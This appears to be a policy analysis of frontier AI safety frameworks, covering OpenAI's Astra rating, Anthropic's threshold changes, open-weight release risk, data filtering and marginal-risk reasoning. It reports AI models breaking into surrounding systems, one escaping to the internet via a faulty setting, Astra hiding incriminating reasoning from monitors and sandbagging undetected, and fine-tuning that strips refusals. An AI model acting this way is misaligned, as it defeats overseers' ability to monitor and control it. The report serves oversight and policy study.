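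OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have had to stop the remaining 8.5%. The company reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work to protect businesses and government agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

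OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not repeat what happened at Hugging Face. It gave models some of the hardest tasks from the test involved in that attack and watched whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. With its usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests without being noticed, it succeeded. This makes good behaviour in a test somewhat less reassuring, though it does not show that Astra would underperform without being asked.

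### After Astra's release

The stricter controls did not stop every escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November account of its risk management, describes how a research model in training used a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access on September 20. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is much faster than the old procedure, but people or monitors still have to notice the problem first.

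OpenAI said in its November account that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the research environment. It also requires more evidence of aligned behaviour during training and prepares safety cases. The company held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Unlike the temporary pauses in August, this decision delayed a whole model's public release.

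OpenAI has since released a second model at the Critical level. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in November. The company said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's developer rated as highly severe. They also used it to help develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These are the company's own figures for a specialised model, so they don't directly confirm Astra's rating, but they make it harder to argue that the Critical level described a distant or imaginary ability.

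On the same day, OpenAI made its older GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it had rated High, available to all approved customers of the same programme. A company can therefore widen access to an ability as defenders fix flaws and it gains experience with its safeguards. But attackers may also benefit if some people with access misuse it or lose control of their accounts.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI is rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross thresholds it first set out in 2023. OpenAI has some good reasons for this. The Hugging Face attack exposed risks during research that the framework had not adequately covered, and a framework written before such abilities existed could easily have other gaps. But OpenAI is also writing the new rules knowing which of its models they will affect.

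### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic found a different way to act before it was certain about automated AI research. Its policy in 2025 set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

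When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it expected its next models to be close to this threshold. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. These reports examine whether a model might misuse its access inside an organisation, for example by hiding flaws in code or distorting the results of safety research. The first, in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

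This spared Anthropic from deciding exactly when a model could replace an entry-level researcher, a difficult judgement with no clear test. It also directed attention to what could go wrong if the model was already capable enough. But a report only adds safety if it leads the company to find and fix weaknesses, or to hold back a model when the report's argument fails. Because the developer is assessing its own product, the report's value also depends heavily on outside review.

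Anthropic's November 2026 declaration about its current research threshold, which it based on expected progress, suggests that the company was right to begin preparing when it did. We can't use the declaration to judge whether Opus 4.6 could have replaced an entry-level researcher, because the threshold concerns the overall pace of research.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the new CB-2

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups with biological or chemical weapons if it had no safeguards. It still concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but added extra safeguards to Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

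The April definition of CB-2, still in force, required a model to "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic's finding seems to put Mythos 5 close to meeting the requirement for help, so the judgement that it was below the threshold depended heavily on the rest of the definition.

Under the July definition, which Anthropic applied in its August risk report, significant help is no longer enough. A model has to "functionally substitute" for world-leading specialists, though the damage threshold is lower.

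Anthropic has a reasonable case for calling the change a clarification, because "significant help" is vague. A search engine or a good textbook can significantly help a capable team, but few people would want to restrict either as dangerous weapons technology. Evaluators can test substitution more directly by comparing people who have the model with people who have a specialist, as Anthropic's crop-disease exercise partly did. The lower damage requirement also brings some weapons under CB-2 that the April definition excluded.

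Critics of safety frameworks have often said that companies move their thresholds when their models reach them, and the timing supports this less favourable interpretation. Anthropic raised the amount of help required only weeks after it had found that a model could provide significant help. A model that gave a team substantial help with a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but couldn't fully replace the team's leading scientist, would meet the April definition but not the July one, even though the risk would be the same.

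The extra safeguards are evidence that Anthropic did not change the definition mainly to avoid protecting Mythos 5, since it would then have had little reason to introduce them before the change. The new definition may matter more for later models. A company can withdraw voluntary protections more easily than those its policy requires.

Anthropic could make it easier to tell whether it clarified its threshold or relaxed it by judging its models under both the old and new definitions for a year. If both definitions led to the same decisions, the change would look much more like a clarification. If several models crossed the old threshold but not the new one, outsiders could see how much the company had relaxed its rule and ask it to justify the change.

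### How much doubt is enough?

OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out" for both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. Even thousands of failed attempts can't rule out an ability completely, so a developer that uses this standard must have in mind some probability below which it would stop worrying.

OpenAI gave no such probability when it announced its preliminary judgement on Astra. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 3% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. It would add protections if its limit were 1% but not if its limit were 5%, and it could justify either decision in the same words. Stating the limit would let outsiders check whether the developer applied it consistently.

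Even without a number, the standard matters when evidence is poor. Weak tests lead to fewer protections if a developer has to prove that a model is dangerous before acting, but to more if it has to show that the model is safe enough. The second requirement gives the developer a good reason to improve its tests, although it may also be tempted to choose ones that the model is likely to fail.

OpenAI's High label for biology became less useful once the company began applying it to all its recent models, because it no longer distinguished a model that might be just above the threshold from one far above it. To tell them apart, evaluators would need to measure how far each model is from the Critical threshold.

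Anthropic's decisions also show that a company may want more certainty that a model has crossed a threshold when that threshold is higher. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as needing ASL-3 because it hadn't shown that the model was far enough below the threshold. In September 2026 it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. Under the approach it used for Opus 4, that uncertainty might have been enough to treat Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-2. Higher thresholds usually require more expensive protections, which is a reason to demand more evidence before applying them, but the harms they concern are also worse, so waiting for that evidence is riskier. A developer should explain how it weighed the expense against the risk.

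### Which protections were ready?

The table compares how much each developer had prepared and what it learned afterwards.

| Model | Judgement | Protections at that time | What later evidence settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Need for ASL-3 not determined | Ready at release | Later models reached CB-1, but the case of Opus 4 stayed open |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold reached, critical level not | Google sped up work on them | Google placed Gemini 3 Pro between the same lines |
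| ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | Ready at release, after trials on o3 | OpenAI still used the same cautious wording in 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Could not rule out High in cybersecurity | Ready for customers, with gaps inside the company | OpenAI assessed a later model as High |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Below CB-2 | Extra safeguards already added | Anthropic changed the definition |
| Astra | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Not ready, so OpenAI paused some work | OpenAI judged it Critical 25 days later |

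The amount of warning seems to explain much of the difference. OpenAI had almost five months between its "on the cusp" statement and the release of ChatGPT agent, and it used part of that time to try its new safeguards on a less capable model. It had at least eight weeks between its public plans for High cyber risk and the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. For Astra, it changed its assessment after only a few days of new results, then had to interrupt research while it worked out what extra protection it needed.

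OpenAI was less prepared for Astra than the release dates suggest. Its new safeguards were in place by the time customers could use the model, but staff had already been training and testing it for some time. If a model can attack computer systems without a malicious user, the important date is when it first gets access to tools inside the company, so an evaluation before release may come months too late.

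Astra's is the only one of these cases in which a developer suspected that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold and later concluded that it had, and OpenAI made both judgements about its own model. In the other cases, the developer could retest the old model with better tests, try again to draw out its full ability, and publish whether the early precautions had been necessary. This would cost money and might reveal an embarrassing mistake, so companies have little reason to do it voluntarily. Without such checks, they can't learn how often "cannot rule out" described a dangerous model and how often it only reflected a weak test.

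## Why does closeness matter more once model weights are released or stolen?

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block new kinds of misuse, ban accounts or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with copies of the weights that other people hold. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights as "persistent and irreversible", because people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private computers.

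Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, let users keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on a version that no company can change or switch off. But anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to do so, and that the main concern is a smaller group of highly motivated attackers.

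A released model needs a wider safety margin than a hosted one. Its margin has to cover every enhancement that anyone makes for as long as people use the weights, while a hosted model's only has to last until the next test.

Suppose a model has one-tenth of the effective compute at the danger level, and new tools and techniques triple its effective compute each year. A developer that hosts the model and tests it every six months needs to allow for an increase of about 1.7 times between tests. If the developer releases the weights and people use them for three years, it needs to allow for an increase of 27 times. The model would reach the danger level after about two years, and the developer could no longer do anything about it.

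Gains would probably slow as people used up the easy improvements, and many users would move to better models. But a developer should still base its release decision on the best version that others could plausibly build while the weights remain useful.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous such a version could be. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

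The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model's general abilities did not suffer. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser and another to solve security puzzles.

On long-form questions about biological threats, the original model scored 0% because it always refused, while the fine-tuned biology version beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created extra training data for that skill.

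OpenAI mainly compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with a browser.

Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error and the model remained below o3. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many tries when searching public code for flaws, but would risk being caught doing so on a live system.

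Most of the cyber failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. Better agent software might correct some of these, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that theirs was simple. They also had fairly little training data and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The study shows what one very capable team achieved with mid-2025 methods, and others may eventually get more out of the same weights.

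According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers had not fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

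Later figures from Epoch AI are consistent with the claim that gpt-oss did not greatly advance open models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 from 11 days earlier scores 145.8. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the index does not measure biological danger.

### What outside reviewers could check

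METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR counted eight as implemented, including five of the six it considered most urgent, and thought OpenAI had partly addressed the sixth. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of its protocol test that had overestimated the models' performance.

The review was narrow because OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR said this process did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft.

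METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how far below High the fine-tuned model was.

This matters because o3 was itself close to the threshold. It exceeded the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, but fell short on the fourth, a protocol test, and on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. The public case that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended heavily on weakness at solving practical laboratory problems. If someone later fixed that weakness, the published results would no longer clearly place the model below the threshold.

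METR also pointed out that OpenAI's assumptions excluded some better-resourced groups. A biology start-up, for example, could extensively retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the new weights. An attacker could then start from those weights without paying for the retraining, and might spend far less than the total cost of closing the gap.

No outside team appears to have published a full replication of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The machine learning conference ICLR accepted the paper in 2026, but peer reviewers do not normally repeat an experiment of this size. Outside researchers can download gpt-oss and test it, but they don't have OpenAI's training software, its internal datasets or the fine-tuned versions.

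### The safety gap in larger models

Most developers of open-weight models had published much less evidence than OpenAI. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) looked at public documents from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek for *The Safety Gap Toolkit* and found no sign that these companies had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimated dangerous capability as the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests multiplied by its accuracy on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

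Among the models tested from Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, to 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. The models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests when safeguards were in place, but with up to 95% without safeguards.

If we apply the 5% and 95% figures to both ends of the range, the smallest model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 when it lost its safeguards, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The gap would therefore grow from about 0.50 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest, because larger models know more. Removing the safeguards had little effect on how much a model knew.

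Tests of only the original models would have shown almost no increase in danger with model size, because the larger models' better refusals hid their greater knowledge. The one clear exception was a 70-billion-parameter model that complied with harmful requests more often even with its safeguards.

The same pattern appeared in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, but two families are not enough to establish a general rule. The measure is also crude, because a model might answer harmless questions well and dangerous ones poorly, which would make the gap smaller than it appears.

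### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in its weights. If a developer also removes documents about dangerous subjects before training begins, an attacker has to teach the model the missing subject as well as stop it from refusing, which should put the model further from the threshold.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of key terms to flag about 8% of the documents in the main training data. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document. In another, they used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents for the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

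The filtered models did poorly on proxy questions for dangerous biology, but their other abilities did not measurably suffer. They also substantially resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers usually need no more than a few hundred steps to undo protections added after training.

Three hundred million tokens is more than 2,000 full-length books, so finding enough relevant text could be a serious obstacle. But it is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens used to train the models, so the computing would still cost little compared with the original training. Filtering may therefore add much more to the data and expertise an attacker needs than to the computing cost.

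Filtering has other limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. A protection added after training helped with this, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood attacks that combined further training with supplied information.
- Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and no such reduction.
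- The method may be less suitable for cybersecurity. Much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful.

Filtering's advantage over other protections also depends on the kind of filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge a model has already learned. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after token filtering as after unlearning. Filtering's advantage grew with model size, but larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training compute, to recover what filtering had removed.

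A newer method goes further by suppressing unwanted knowledge throughout the original training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that a model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one protected by filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. The study used medical knowledge as a stand-in and a 1-billion-parameter model, so the result may not hold for dangerous subjects or much larger models.

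The evidence is less encouraging for models trained on biological sequences instead of text. Their developers have often left data about viruses out of training, but *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may still be able to recover harmful capabilities.

### Why security has to come before the threshold

A stolen model is in some ways worse than a released one. The developer may not know about the theft, defenders may not know to prepare, and the thief probably has a reason to want the model. Improving security afterwards does nothing about the stolen copy.

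A developer has to secure a model before it becomes dangerous, because a thief can take it while it is below the threshold and improve it later. Suppose a developer expects to cross a threshold in eight months, its effective compute grows fourfold every six months, and a thief could add an enhancement equivalent to five times more effective compute. That enhancement is worth about seven months of the developer's progress, so the developer will have a model that a thief could push over the threshold in about one month. If the necessary security takes a year to build, the developer should have started 11 months ago.

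Some security measures take a long time because they change how a whole company works. For example, limiting who can access the weights may mean rebuilding the systems that researchers use every day. The developer also has to protect older versions and backups, since a thief could improve any of them.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard shows that a developer can guard against many kinds of weight theft, though gaps may remain. When Anthropic adopted it for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the security part covered theft by criminal groups, terrorist organisations, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that handle the weights, and state hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately.

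Anthropic's policy at the time excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, a small number of other groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had or could request access to the systems that handled the weights. Anthropic did not claim that ASL-3 would stop these attackers, though the controls could still make theft harder for them.

Whether these exclusions are acceptable depends on the threshold. The novices covered by CB-1 are unlikely to steal the weights. A state that stole them might keep them secret, and then novices would gain nothing, but they could gain a great deal if the weights leaked. CB-2 covers well-resourced teams, and a state may already have one, so the case for defending against states is stronger for a model near CB-2. States could also pay for far more fine-tuning than the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss.

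### How long does holding a model back help?

A developer that keeps its own weights secure still can't stop other companies from releasing a similar model. Holding a model back can therefore keep its capabilities from attackers only until another company releases one like it.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index. The gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

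AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model independently. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, while its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December.

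The table combines these results with others from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its research.

| Source and date | Ability | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
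| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is steadily growing or shrinking. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' full abilities, so it probably overestimated the gap slightly.

A large advance in closed models could widen the gap. AISI warned that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will soon match the jumps it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it had overtaken GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks.

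If a lag of four to seven months applied to Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open model with similar cyber abilities would appear between January and April 2027. OpenAI's controls on Astra would not apply to that model, which might also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was less capable on these attacks.

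Holding a model back could gain more time than these figures suggest. They start at the release of closed models, so they leave out any time that a developer keeps a finished model private. If other companies learn partly by training on a closed model's answers, keeping it private would also slow them down. More time may pass before a capability becomes widely accessible. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

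The extra time helps only if defenders can use it. Suppose a developer gives software makers early access to a new model, and they need ten months to fix most of the flaws it can find. At a steady pace, they will have done 40% of that work if an open model catches up after four months, or 70% if it takes seven.

Attackers may be able to use a published security fix to build an attack before users receive the fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by delivering published fixes to users sooner.

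Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt much faster than defenders, and that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

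AISI's and CAISI's cyber results are also weak evidence of how long an open model would take to match a dangerous biological capability. A delay of a few months may help substantially when the main defence is a software update. Developing a vaccine or passing a law on DNA synthesis usually takes longer, so the same delay would protect people less against a biological threat unless that work had already begun.

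## Does comparing each model with the last one hide a growing risk?

A developer can argue that releasing a model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds, given what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If R₀ is the chance of a particular harm without the release and R₁ is the chance with it, the marginal risk is R₁ − R₀. A release that raises the annual chance of harm from 1% to 1.1% has a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points, however capable the model is.

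Each of these comparisons can be accurate while the total risk keeps growing, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

### Why count only the added risk?

Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks a year with a certain model, but could have carried out 90 of them just as well with a free model. Withholding the original model would prevent only 10 attacks. Someone who blamed it for all 100 would overstate its effect tenfold, and might give up valuable research and defensive uses for much less safety than they expected.

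The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) takes this approach. It is a second public draft of voluntary guidelines, apparently not finalized, and covers only the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". The institute, since renamed CAISI, recommends that developers consider which tools attackers already have, including existing models, and assess what the new model adds. It also notes that existing tools may serve attackers better than a new model, and that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more.

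SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, took a similar position. It asked the institute to take more account of how open a model is, and cited another US agency's recommendation to judge open-weight models by their marginal risk.

Comparing models is also easier than estimating their total risk. If a developer overestimates the danger of two models by the same factor, it will still be right about which is more dangerous and by what ratio. But the institute warns that some tests show only how a model performs relative to another model or to people. To learn how dangerous the new model is, evaluators also need evidence about the old one.

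The argument for release holds only if an existing model is a real substitute for the new one. A hosted model that blocks dangerous biology questions is not a substitute for open weights that anyone can strip of safeguards. If an equal open model is still several months away, as has been typical in cybersecurity, holding the new model back gains that much time.

### Ten releases that each add 10%

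If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, the risk ends up at about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10).

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 10% |
| 3rd | 10% | 33% |
| 5th | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 10% | 159% |

If a developer treats a 25% increase as significant, no release is significant compared with its predecessor, but the third is already significant compared with the original level. A developer could also make a large improvement look harmless by splitting it into ten small releases.

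Small increases are also much harder to detect. Suppose 20% of novices can complete some task with the original tools. An uplift trial would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%. It would need only about 32 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 52%, the result of ten successive 10% relative increases. Trials of ordinary size could therefore miss the increase from each model to the next but easily detect the total increase over the original tools.

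The 10% figure is invented, and real increases are unlikely to be so regular. Several releases might add nothing, and then one might provide a step that attackers had been missing. Comparing each model with the last is least reliable when danger grows gradually, but it would work well in this case because the increase would come all at once.

The baseline also moves when developers follow the institute's advice to count existing models among the tools attackers have. That is reasonable when deciding whether to withhold one particular model. But the institute also advises developers to look at how people have misused similar models and to prioritize testing for a risk that a less capable model already presents. The older model's availability lowers the new model's marginal risk, but its record of misuse is a reason for concern about both models.

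### When two companies cite each other

Suppose the annual chance of some harm is 1% if neither of two companies releases a model, and 2% if either or both do. Once both models are available, withdrawing one would leave the risk at 2%, so each company can correctly say that its own marginal risk is zero, even though together they have doubled the risk.

The same reasoning can lead both companies to release their models, because each will conclude that holding back would achieve nothing if it expects the other to go ahead. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But the risk from a rival's model is avoidable if the rival is releasing it only because it expects Anthropic to release its own.

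### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU code

If a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model, the EU code of practice does not require the company to arrange independent external evaluations for the risk in question. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

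A talk on the website of FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives an example in which this makes sense. If a developer trains large, medium and small models together and shows that the largest is safe, it has little more to do for the other two as long as they have similar safeguards. A comparison with a stronger model can't hide a growing risk in this way. Comparing a new model with a slightly weaker predecessor can, so the conditions in the European Commission's text matter more there:

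- The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025.
- The company must know enough about the reference model. The code assumes this for the company's own models and for others whose weights and other necessary details it has, so a company would struggle to rely on a rival's closed model.
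- The new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to occur. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
- The company must not know of any difference in tools, safeguards or other features that could materially increase the risk. It also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for errors and missing information.

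A company may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, these increases could add up. For example, ten successive increases of 2% would take a benchmark score from 50 to 61.

The code seems to prevent this. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemptions has presumably not done so. Every lightly assessed model would then have to be close to a fully assessed one. The Commission could remove any doubt by saying so.

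The code has two other weak points. It lets a company use a model from before July 2025 as a reference even if nobody assessed that model under the code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. It also lets companies compare scores on "light-weight benchmarks", but equal scores mean little if both models are near the maximum score.

If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. This deadline limits how long the company can rely on a bad comparison, but it would not help much if the newer model's weights had already been released.

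### OpenAI's clause on unsafe rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line was a focus of criticism. OpenAI set four limits on its use. It would first have to:

1. confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed;
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
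3. judge that the adjustment would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The fourth limit would stop two companies with this clause from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards, because neither could make its own weaker than the other's. But the more careful company could still lower its safeguards almost to the other's level. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse and a rival's stop 60%. If OpenAI lowered its own to 61%, they would still be more protective than the rival's, but the share of misuse getting through them would rise from 5% to 39%.

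The third limit ought to rule that out, especially if OpenAI has many more users. But OpenAI could argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway, so weaker safeguards on its own model would add little risk. The announcement also gave no figure for what counts as a meaningful increase. If each adjustment raised the risk by 5%, five of them would raise it by 28%.

Public acknowledgement is the easiest of these limits for outsiders to check, though they would also need OpenAI's estimate of the added risk. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in 2026 and may not keep the clause.

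### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

Anthropic's policy once required a pause if protections were not ready in time, as Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this requirement with an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors".

 The table gives its main terms in the wording of the July edition.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
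|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
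| At least one close competitor lacks strong protections | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the other three leave out. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its judgement. Even the commitment in the first row lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

"Highly capable" refers only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so these commitments to delay do not apply to a model that crosses only CB-1 or CB-2. The commitments also require evidence that may be hard to get. If four competitors are close, and Anthropic has an independent 70% chance of obtaining strong evidence that each one is well protected, it has only a 24% chance of obtaining it for all four.

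Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep developing its models. In July 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had "not yet arisen".

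The policy places some limits on the argument. Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk even if its marginal contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules make the argument more visible, but they set no level of total risk at which Anthropic must stop.

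### Keeping the baseline fixed

One remedy is to compare every model with the tools available before a stated date. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for its lower biological threshold, and Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline for CB-2. In the ten-release example, the developer would report a 159% increase by the tenth release, instead of ten increases of 10%.

A fixed baseline becomes harder to reproduce as it ages. Evaluators can still run open-weight models from 2023, but they can't easily recreate the internet as it was that year or find participants who have learned nothing from newer models. If the comparison group has benefited from recent AI, a trial will understate the uplift.

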